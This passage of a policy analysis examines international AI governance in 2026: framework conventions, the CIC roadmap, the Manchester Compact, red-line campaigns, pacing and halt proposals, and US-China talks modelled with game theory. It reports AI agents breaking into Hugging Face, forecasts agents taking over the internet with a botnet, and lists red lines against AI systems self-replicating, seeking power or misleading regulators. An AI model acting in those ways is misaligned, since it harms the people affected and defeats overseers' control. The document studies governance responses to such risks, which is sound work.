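Soft law also lets governments adjust rules as they learn. A government that can't predict how burdensome a rule will be may refuse to be bound by it but agree to try it. If officials discover after a year that a guideline's computing threshold misses the models they worry about, they can change it at the next meeting.

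Finally, states lose less sovereignty because they can still interpret their promises and withdraw from them, which matters most in areas close to national security.

All three reasons apply to AI, but Abbott and Snidal's theory supports the gradualists less than it first appears to. They also argue that hard law is worthwhile when a state could gain a lot by cheating and others would struggle to notice, which describes a race to build frontier models fairly well. They add that soft law is often an end in itself rather than a step towards hard law. Their theory explains why governments started with principles, but it gives no assurance that they will move on to binding duties.

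### The framework convention as a design

A framework convention builds the later steps into the first agreement. It is a binding treaty whose initial duties are general. It usually contains an aim, definitions, a duty to cooperate and exchange information, a regular conference of the parties and a small secretariat.

Specific duties come later, in protocols, which are separate treaties that each party can join or decline. For instance, the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer set no limits on chemicals, and the Montreal Protocol added them two years later. Details that are likely to change are often put in annexes, which the parties can usually amend more quickly than the treaty itself.

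An AI convention could define what counts as an incident and create the conference. A first protocol could add the duty to warn other governments about break-ins by AI agents. An annex could set the computing threshold, which the parties would adjust as developers learned to train strong models with less computing power.

This design lets a cautious government take part without blocking the others, and it partly answers Kratsios's worry about rules that are hard to correct. But nothing obliges the parties to write a protocol, and the countries with the leading developers can stay out of any protocol the others write.

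### The CIC roadmap

The most detailed gradualist plan for the UN came out six months before the Geneva meeting. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, start from the number of separate efforts, citing a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025. The UN's advisory body had already hoped, in *Governing AI for Humanity*, to turn this "patchwork of evolving initiatives" into a coherent whole. Camelli and de Mooij propose a single "Global AI Governance Roadmap" with six annexes:

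- **Annex I:** a common framework for testing frontier models, with shared risk categories, thresholds for disclosure and minimum transparency requirements
- **Annex II:** a declaration on information integrity, covering labels for AI-generated media, elections and human oversight
- **Annex III:** wider access to computing power, data and skills, with a voluntary trust fund
- **Annex IV:** guidelines for governments' own use of AI, including independent audits and rules for contractors
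- **Annex V:** a minimum standard for documentation, with templates that let countries recognise one another's rules
- **Annex VI:** a paper on how to coordinate the existing bodies, for example through a council or an observatory.

Governments would write the roadmap over 24 months. In the first six months, they would consult, map existing initiatives and endorse the list of annexes. Over the next year, they would hold thematic meetings, with technical briefs from the Panel. In the last six months, they would negotiate a text and send it to the General Assembly. They would finish in January 2028, counting from the plan's publication.

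The plan links safety measures to the access that the G77 wants. It is layered like a framework convention but lacks the legal force of one. Camelli and de Mooij describe a first version whose annexes are "frameworks rather than binding obligations". Elsewhere they want "enforceable expectations" for platforms and states on information integrity. They may mean that enforcement would come later, but they set no date for it.

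Annex I depends heavily on the Panel, which Camelli and de Mooij expect to define testing protocols and recommend benchmarks. The Panel is not allowed to prescribe policy, so governments might have to widen its mandate first. They would also have to find money. Camelli and de Mooij note that the UN gave the Dialogue no new regular funding.

The plan soon fell behind schedule. Governments negotiated nothing in Geneva, so they could not endorse the annexes there. The consultations before May 2027 give the plan's supporters another chance.

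### The Manchester Compact

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced the other current proposal on 30 November 2026, while answering questions from a parliamentary committee. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20 in 2027 and wants the group to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office (2026), in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, lists four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
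- Developers are open about the risks they know of and report incidents quickly, so that governments and the public hear about them.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first three guardrails are close to the familiar principles of human oversight, transparency and accountability. Incident reports and outside checks make them somewhat more specific. The table compares all four with CIC's Annex I, the part of the roadmap that deals most directly with frontier safety.

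| Blank | CIC roadmap, Annex I | Manchester Compact |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Unclear, but probably frontier developers and national regulators | Developers |
| What triggers the duty? | Disclosure thresholds that governments have yet to set | For reports, an incident, with no definition |
| What must they do? | Test models under a common framework and disclose a minimum of information | Disclose known risks, report incidents and accept independent checks |
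| By when? | No deadline for developers | "Quick" reports, with no time limit |
| Who checks? | No body named | Independent experts, not named |
| What follows a breach? | No penalty | No penalty |

The British announcement does not specify whether the Compact would be binding. Some of the open questions may soon be answered, because Britain's AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026.

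The first guardrail will be the hardest to turn into a duty. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the institute's directors told Burnham in a letter on 29 November that nobody knows how to make a model reliably act as its developers intend. A government can't sensibly require a result that no company can guarantee, but it could require monitoring, a tested way to shut a model down, and a report when either fails.

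In the same announcement, the British government made a precise commitment on cybersecurity. It promised to pass a bill that requires serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours, with fines for those who cut corners. Parliament can impose that deadline on companies in Britain, but in the G20 Burnham needs the agreement of governments that want different things.

The G20's latest text on technology shows how far apart its members are. In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), ministers called on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty". They preferred existing rules for each sector, wanted new regulation only where those rules leave gaps, and described international cooperation as voluntary. Before the Miami summit, a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies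 (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) concludes that Britain can lead on guardrails but needs the support of both the United States and China.

Burnham could build on one sentence in the Carolina Principles, in which the ministers, including the American hosts, supported international standards written by standards bodies. The G20 might therefore accept a common test for dangerous abilities, or a common form for incident reports, as a technical standard, even though it would not accept a new regulator.

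### Whether AI moves faster than the sequence

The most serious objection is that this approach takes too long. The General Assembly called for a Dialogue in September 2024, and governments will first try to agree on its substance in May 2027, more than two and a half years later. Most of the five steps would still remain after that. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face 11 months after the adoption of the resolution that set up the Panel and the Dialogue.

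Burnham said that AI able to improve itself "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If he is right, and leaders take some years to turn a compact signed in 2027 into duties, those duties could arrive after the developments that prompted the compact.

A slow start could also lock in a weak design. PassBlue's *The UN is looking at AI from the wrong side* (2026) points out that the form of nuclear oversight governments settled on between 1953 and 1957 lasted for the next 70 years.

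Gradualists can answer that the steps can overlap. Standards bodies can work on tests while diplomats argue about definitions, and a few countries can try out a shared reporting form without waiting for the other 190. This would save time on the technical work, but it would not speed up the decision to accept a duty, which depends on what governments want.

The slow work could also help if that decision came suddenly. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically feasible only in a crisis. Governments that had already agreed on definitions and forms could then act within weeks. But this is a bleak defence, since the crisis might be the harm the measures were meant to prevent.

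### Whether vague agreement relieves the pressure

Another objection is that weak agreements can get in the way of strong ones. A leader who has signed a declaration can tell voters that the problem is being dealt with, and officials who spend a year on its wording have less time for other work.

The British government plans to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the G20 talks drag on, the Compact could delay a law that Britain is free to pass alone.

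California, New York and Illinois, however, all passed their AI laws after years of vague international declarations, which evidently did not remove the pressure on their legislators. Probably few people in those states had heard of the declarations, though, so a prominent agreement between leaders might do more to reduce that pressure.

If the talks are at an early stage, later texts should fill more of the six blanks than earlier ones. The summits have gone the other way, from a promise of thresholds in Seoul to no mention of risk in New Delhi. The UN has moved slightly forward, from a summary by two co-chairs to a text that governments must agree on. The gradualist view is therefore easier to defend for the UN than for the summits.

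### Why a deep treaty might fail sooner

The gradualists' best reply is that skipping the early steps could produce a treaty that collapses.

*Example: a binding duty without a definition*

Countries A and B sign a treaty that requires each to report "serious AI incidents" to the other within 72 hours. They leave the term undefined because they are in a hurry. A month later, an agent run by a company in B copies private files from a ministry in A. Nobody is hurt, so B does not consider the incident serious and sends no report. When A finds out, it accuses B of breaking the treaty. B believes it has complied, and A stops sending its own reports.

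Here the treaty has left the two governments trusting each other less, though neither meant to cheat. As a treaty requires more, such disputes will arise more often and each will do more damage.

This is a good argument against writing a broad treaty quickly, but it is weaker against a narrow treaty, because the two governments could have avoided their quarrel with a single paragraph defining a serious incident. Negotiators can write the definitions for a single duty while they negotiate it, as the drafters of the three American state laws did.

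## The case for a few binding limits now

Some scientists, campaigners and company leaders think governments have enough principles and should now agree on a short list of bans or duties. Their proposals range from banning one use of AI that almost every country already condemns to stopping anyone from training more powerful models.

### Requests to the Security Council

The outside experts who briefed the UN Security Council in September 2026 mostly made narrow requests, which Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reported in some detail:

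- Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted ways for governments to assess frontier models and verify commitments, common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control, and a system for notifying other countries of incidents that affect global security.
- Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and how risky they are, fast and accurate reporting of incidents, and secure channels for sharing news of vulnerabilities.
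- Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of an AI incident, a shared reporting mechanism, and agreements to promote technical methods that make AI safe by design.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent did.

*Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) led with the biological weapons ban, the only specific prohibition that any of the four speakers requested. All four wanted governments to learn more about incidents. Gradualists want that too, but they would settle the definitions first and leave the duty to report for later.

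Bengio also called for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc reported. That would be a much bigger change than a reporting rule, because a developer would have to wait for permission before going ahead instead of telling the government afterwards what happened.

### Red lines and the end-of-2026 deadline

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society launched in September 2025, is broader. It urges governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including 11 former heads of state and ministers.

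The organisers distinguish between prohibited uses, which concern what people do with AI, and prohibited behaviours, which concern what the systems themselves can do. Their examples of uses include social scoring and letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. Prohibited behaviours would include a system copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation. Another line would forbid any system that people could not shut down immediately after losing control of it.

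However, the campaign does not endorse any particular red line. It leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats, so its signatories have agreed that there should be limits but not what those limits should be. Mittelstadt found a similar problem with principles. The organisers report that the same six areas of risk, including loss of control, offensive hacking and children's safety, came up in each of six workshops. But this is weak evidence of what governments would accept, because people who attend a workshop on red lines are probably sympathetic already.

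The organisers also suggested steps for meeting the deadline. Governments could endorse an initial set of red lines at the New Delhi summit, and the Geneva Dialogue could produce a document listing clear and verifiable ones. By the end of 2026, either the General Assembly could invite countries to negotiate or a group of willing governments could start work on a treaty.

In New Delhi, governments endorsed a declaration that does not mention risk. In Geneva, Guterres named red lines as a priority, but none of the co-chairs' four areas of convergence includes them. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on a list of red lines, and none of the main forums had opened negotiations on one, so they will almost certainly miss the deadline.

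American opposition was clear from the start. Two days after the campaign began, Kratsios rejected global governance of AI at a Security Council debate (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

### The scientists' red lines

Chinese and Western scientists had already drafted specific red lines in Beijing in 2024, at one of a series of meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they agreed that no AI system should:

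- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
- act to increase its power and influence unduly
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
- carry out cyberattacks by itself that cause serious financial loss or similar harm
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

The scientists put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show through tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that their systems will not cross a line. They also wanted developers and government funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

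These lines are clearer than most principles, but governments could still disagree about whether a system had crossed one. For example, Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the July attack on Hugging Face did minimal economic damage. One government could say that OpenAI's agents had crossed the line on cyberattacks, while another could say that the loss was not serious enough.

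### Pacing the frontier

Amodei takes that attack as a reason to slow down anyway. He also argues that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is increasingly able to help build its successors. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His plan has three steps:

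1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this alone and wants governments to require it of other companies.
2. Companies in democracies agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support for some of this, because competition law makes it difficult.
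3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Companies would keep training models under this plan, but would take enough time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes five elements for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing. Amodei still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

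More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had made a more cautious request in July, asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

### Caps and halts

The broadest proposals would stop frontier development for years. *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* quotes the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

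Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, drafted an agreement with a similar aim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict dangerous research and the scale of training. People could keep using current, safe AI. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 computing operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the California, New York and Illinois laws, so it would stop frontier training.

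Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has proposed a deal meant to make cheating pointless. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, several companies in different countries would reach similar levels of ability, so that no single project built an overwhelming lead. If the deal collapsed, the two sides would destroy any computing power added since it began. To make this possible, they could give each other control of kill switches or build new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada.

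In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Kokotajlo's colleague Lifland (2026) wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, and then negotiate a slowdown with China. If China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it.

Lifland and Amodei disagree mainly about how long it will take to make powerful AI safe. If another year or two is enough, the United States might be able to use its lead over China to develop AI more carefully. Lifland thinks it will take many years, far longer than that lead, so he thinks an international agreement will probably be necessary.

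### What the proposals leave blank

The table applies the six blanks to the ban Amodei suggested, as Xinhua reported it, and to the much wider prohibition in the Statement on Superintelligence.

| Blank | Ban on AI for biological weapons | Ban on superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | Every country | Empty |
| What triggers the duty? | Using AI to develop a biological weapon | Developing superintelligence, with no measurable threshold |
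| What must they do? | Prohibit it | Prohibit it |
| By when? | Empty | No start date; ends with scientific consensus and public support |
| Who checks? | Governments, through systems that they have yet to build | Empty |
| What follows a breach? | Empty | Empty |

Neither proposal is an operational commitment yet, which is unsurprising for a speech and a two-line statement. But a proposal can be narrow without being precise. Scher and colleagues propose a far broader agreement than Amodei's ban, yet theirs is more precise because it sets a threshold in computing operations and would check compliance by tracking AI chips.

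### Why supporters do not want to wait

Supporters of all these proposals argue that a government can lift a ban after three months, but that some harms are irreversible because nobody can recall a virus or a published model.

*Example: a three-month test*

Suppose a developer wants to publish a model's weights, and a three-month test would show whether the model can help someone make a dangerous virus. Waiting for the result would cost society $200 million in lost benefits, and releasing a dangerous model would cost $100 billion. If there is a 1 in 50 chance that the model is dangerous, publishing now has an expected cost of $2 billion, ten times the cost of waiting. The two costs are equal at a 1 in 500 chance, and at 1 in 1,000 the expected cost of publishing now is $100 million, half the cost of waiting.

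Kratsios and Bengio could both accept this arithmetic and still disagree about the rule, because nobody knows the real probability. The argument is strongest for a short delay that produces useful information, and weaker for a long halt, which can also cause irreversible harm by delaying cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade.

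Supporters also argue against waiting for an accident to show that limits are needed. The Hugging Face attack was a warning that did little damage, but the next one might do more. The 6 to 12 months in Amodei's forecast would end between March and September 2027. The second UN Dialogue meets in May and the review of the Global Digital Compact takes place in September, so on his forecast the damage could come before governments had opened negotiations. The forecast comes from one company's leader and could easily be wrong, but treaties take so long to negotiate that governments would have to start before they knew whether it was right.

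Their third claim is that a narrow rule is easier to agree on and to check. The red-lines campaign calls its proposals the "lowest common denominator" and points out that governments negotiated treaties on nuclear and biological weapons during the Cold War. In 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. This shows that rivals can agree on a single sentence about AI, though the agreement includes no way to check compliance.

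The claim that narrow limits are easier to check is less reliable. Training a frontier model takes a large data centre full of specialised chips, which is hard to hide. But someone could run a published model on a few machines, where no inspector would look, and ask it for help with a pathogen. A narrow ban on that use could therefore be harder to check than a wide cap on training.

### Bans on what nobody defends

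Critics object that governments agree on narrow bans because the bans change nothing. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, virtually every country has already promised never to develop biological weapons (Fluegel, 2025, *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*). The convention covers biological agents "whatever their origin or method of production", which includes any that AI helped to design. Security Council resolution 1540 already requires countries to keep such weapons from terrorists. A new ban would therefore add very little on paper.

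The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a body that checks compliance, which has overseen the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. This history suggests that a ban needs a way to check compliance, so repeating the prohibition would probably matter less than Amodei's other request, for ways to assess what frontier models can do. A useful rule might require AI developers, as neither convention does, to test whether a model gives real help with a pathogen and, if it does, to hold it back until their safeguards work.

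Washington may also be easiest to persuade on this subject. In September 2025, President Trump promised to lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". That system would use AI to check for weapons, while Amodei wants the AI itself to be checked. Still, governments could present a testing duty as a way to enforce an existing treaty, without the new global structure that Kratsios opposes.

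### Whether anyone could enforce a halt

The wide proposals would change behaviour, but critics doubt that anyone could enforce them. *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a slowdown as an extremely complex form of arms control. It quotes Anthropic's view that a meaningful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries "agreeing to stop under the same conditions", each able to verify that the others had stopped.

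Supporters reply that governments can track the chips that training requires, and *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys several other ways to check compliance. Calling a cap on the largest training runs "unenforceable" is probably too strong. A ban on research would be harder to enforce, because a small team can test an idea on relatively few chips. A fixed cap would weaken, however, as training became more efficient.

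The greater difficulty is political, and Scher and colleagues accept that the will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Josefely cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, but people can think so without supporting a treaty that halts development.

### Who gains from the rules

Some critics are more suspicious of the people making the proposals. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, but argues that every part of his plan would benefit Anthropic. The company was ahead of its rivals and preparing to go public. His plan would have the government require other companies to adopt testing practices that Anthropic already had.

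Karpf also doubts that embedded evaluators would stay independent. Bank supervisors can do their job because the government requires them to be there and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator with a desk at Anthropic and a fifth of the pay of the engineers nearby would eventually apply for a job there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

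The commercial interest extends to foreign policy. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid helping the Chinese Communist Party catch up. Amodei proposes keeping export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety. A Chinese official could reasonably see that as a request for China to slow down while it is behind.

But a proposal that helps its author can still be right. Bengio, who does not run a frontier company, asked the Council for licensing, which is stricter than anything Amodei requested there. Ed Miliband, Britain's foreign secretary, took the company leaders' warnings as a reason to rely less on those leaders. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes him as saying that preventing disaster "cannot be left to them".

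Amodei's November essay also answers part of Karpf's complaint that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas, and wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even if they comply with the law. A company seeking protection from regulators would be unlikely to ask for either. Mowshowitz supports both positions but still considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

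Karpf's point about evaluators is harder to answer, but governments could answer it through the design of the rule. They could choose the evaluators themselves, pay them from a levy on all frontier developers, and bar them for several years from joining a company they had inspected. The levy could rise with a company's revenue, so that a new competitor would pay much less than Anthropic.

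## Would the United States and China accept limits on themselves?

Nearly all the leading AI developers are American or Chinese, so few of the proposed limits would achieve much if both governments refused them. A popular explanation for the lack of safety measures is that both governments will always refuse because each wants to win. The AI100 panel leaned towards this view when it criticised both countries for treating AI as a contest. Sarah Kreps, director of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, put it more mildly in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). She said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI for global competition makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

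Rivalry can block an agreement in two ways. Each country may prefer to race no matter what the other does, or each may be willing to hold back but not trust the other to do so. More trust would help only in the second case.

### Two games

Suppose each government must either limit its frontier developers or let them race, without knowing what the other will do. The table shows how many points each outcome is worth in two games from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what other people choose. The points are invented, and more is better.

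| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries limit themselves | 3 each | 4 each |
| One country races alone | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 3 for the racer, 1 for the other |
| Both countries race | 2 each | 2 each |

In the prisoner's dilemma, if China limits itself, the United States gets 4 points by racing and 3 by limiting itself too. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by limiting itself. Racing is a point better either way. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although both would have had 3 if they had limited themselves.

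In the assurance game, the best choice depends on trust. Let *p* be the probability that China limits itself. The United States can then expect:

- 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* points if it limits itself
- 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* points if it races.

Limiting is better when 1 + 3*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, which is when *p* is above one half. If *p* is 0.6, limiting is worth 2.8 points and racing 2.6. If *p* is 0.4, limiting is worth 2.2 and racing 2.4. In the prisoner's dilemma, limiting is worth 1 + 2*p* and racing 2 + 2*p*, so racing is better by one point however likely the other country is to limit itself.

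Trust helps only if both countries see the choice as an assurance game. If the United States has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, it will race whatever China does. If the Chinese government understands this, it will race too, because it gets 2 points by racing and 1 by limiting itself.

Countries can sometimes cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that repeats every year, because a country that cheats can expect retaliation. Cheating gains it 1 point in the first year but loses it 1 point in every later year, when both sides race. If a government values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, those losses add up to *d*/(1 − *d*), which exceeds the gain when *d* is above one half. Retaliation deters cheating only if the other side notices the cheating and the game continues. A government that expects the winner of the race to stay ahead permanently has no reason to fear retaliation.

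### What would tell the games apart

Watching two countries race does not show which game they are in, because they also race in an assurance game when they distrust each other. Three other kinds of evidence would be more useful:

- how leaders rank winning alone against a world in which both sides hold back
- whether a government refuses a limit even when it has good evidence that the other side is keeping it
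- whether a government pays for reassurance, for instance by letting foreign experts inspect its developers, which would be pointless in a prisoner's dilemma that the two sides play only once.

Speeches in favour of restraint are weak evidence, because a country in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rival to slow down.

The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, leads the talks with China and has described the stakes most often. In June 2026 he said the "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away, and that there would be "no day after tomorrow" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

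Bessent's remark could fit either game. He was describing the outcome in which the United States falls behind, which is its worst in both, and he did not say whether Washington would rather win alone than have both sides hold back. His fear does mean that Washington would need more trust to limit itself. If falling behind scored −5 instead of 1 in the assurance game, limiting would be worth 9*p* − 5 points, and the United States should limit itself only if *p* were above seven eighths. President Trump's remark that "Whoever wins with AI wins", quoted by ABC News, fits the prisoner's dilemma better because it puts the value on winning.

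The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has made the case for the assurance game. He told China Central Television, the state broadcaster, that the United States and the Soviet Union were able to cooperate to prevent nuclear war because neither wanted one, and that no country today wants AI to take over. A country gains little by racing alone if it might lose control of its own models. A government that considers this danger remote will see more to gain from racing, so governments that disagree about the science of the risk can also disagree about whether they are in an assurance game.

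The payoffs also depend on the measure. A country could lose its lead by slowing frontier development, but it loses no ground in the AI race by keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons.

### San Francisco, Geneva and Lima

When they met near San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House said the purpose was to address the risks of advanced AI and improve its safety. In a chronology, China Central Television said only that the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue between governments.

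The United States and China held one round of the dialogue, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the Chinese broadcaster, the delegations discussed technological risks and global governance. The Americans also complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their industry. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office.

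Biden and Xi reached their main agreement on AI in Lima in November 2024. They affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that both countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments published the statement on nuclear weapons, so neither can easily deny having agreed to it. But as far as outsiders know, humans already made that decision in both countries, so the agreement required no change.

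### Beijing, May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. China Central Television reported that he and Xi had a constructive exchange about AI and agreed to start a government dialogue on it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit led with deals for American workers, farmers and industry. *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compared the two governments' accounts and found that both claimed to have secured stability but meant different things by it.

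China had reasons to talk that had little to do with safety. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026) concluded that Beijing wanted to head off new tariffs and export controls. Asia Times (2026) reported that by July, Chinese commentators were arguing that Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. An official who believes this will treat even a sincere American offer of mutual limits as a trick.

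### Washington, September 2026

On 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House, Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other about AI incidents. Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the Americans kept chip export controls out of the discussion. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

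The two governments then published separate lists of what Trump and Xi had agreed. Their sentences on AI almost match:

- The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November 2026", and an agreement to establish a communication channel for SI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the text. SI is the Trump administration's name for AI.
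- China announced an "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and an agreement to establish a channel for AI incidents. The text is in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026).

According to ABC News, the White House also said that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but China's list uses "AI" throughout. According to that list, the two armed forces would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

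These two texts are the two countries' most specific written commitment on AI safety. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), an analysis from the American non-profit Institute for Security and Technology, still says the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Both descriptions are fair, because each government announced only that it had agreed to build something.

Xi and Trump presented the result differently. Xi said the two countries compete in AI but have even more reasons to cooperate, according to Xinhua's *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 28 September the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to continue the dialogue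 but still regarded the UN as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

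The next day, Bessent told the American television channel CNBC that the two presidents had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he described the agreement in several ways. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without human involvement. A rule for every military decision would cover far more than a rule for the start of major operations.

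China's official account is much shorter. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and make sure AI "always remains under human control". The account contains nothing about guardrails, military decisions or the incident channel. Voice of America reported that no written statement after the talks included the military agreement. Udinmwen adds in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

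For now, the agreement on military AI rests on one official's television interview. The Chinese government has not publicly confirmed the agreement and could later say that Bessent misunderstood. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is therefore firmer than anything from Shenzhen, though it is two years older and covers much less.

Having "a human being involved" might mean little in practice. China Central Television, citing the American network CNN, says American forces had prepared to board a merchant ship because an intelligence report identified its cargo as nuclear material. An officer checked the report at the last moment and found that an analyst had written it with a chatbot, which had got the cargo wrong. Humans were involved at every stage, but the analyst had trusted the chatbot. A useful rule would have to specify who reviews the machine's output, what they can see and how much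 time they have.

### Whether the incident channel exists

The channel probably did not exist in working form by early December 2026. Neither government had announced that it was operating.

The main evidence that the channel exists comes from Kevin Rudd, a former Australian prime minister who heads the Asia Society, an American institute. In a report that China Central Television published on 5 October, he said that, as he understood it, the channel had begun to operate. Rudd is well connected in both capitals, but he was passing on what others had told him. Five weeks later Bessent still spoke of a channel that the two sides had agreed to establish. As late as 17 November, public statements had not specified who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Officials may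 already have exchanged telephone numbers, which could explain Rudd's remark.

| Blank | Incident channel | Humans in military decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act? | The two governments | Presumably both armed forces |
| What triggers the duty? | A "serious" incident involving one side's models, with no definition | Either any military decision or only major actions |
| What must they do? | Warn the other side | Involve a human, in a way that neither side has specified |
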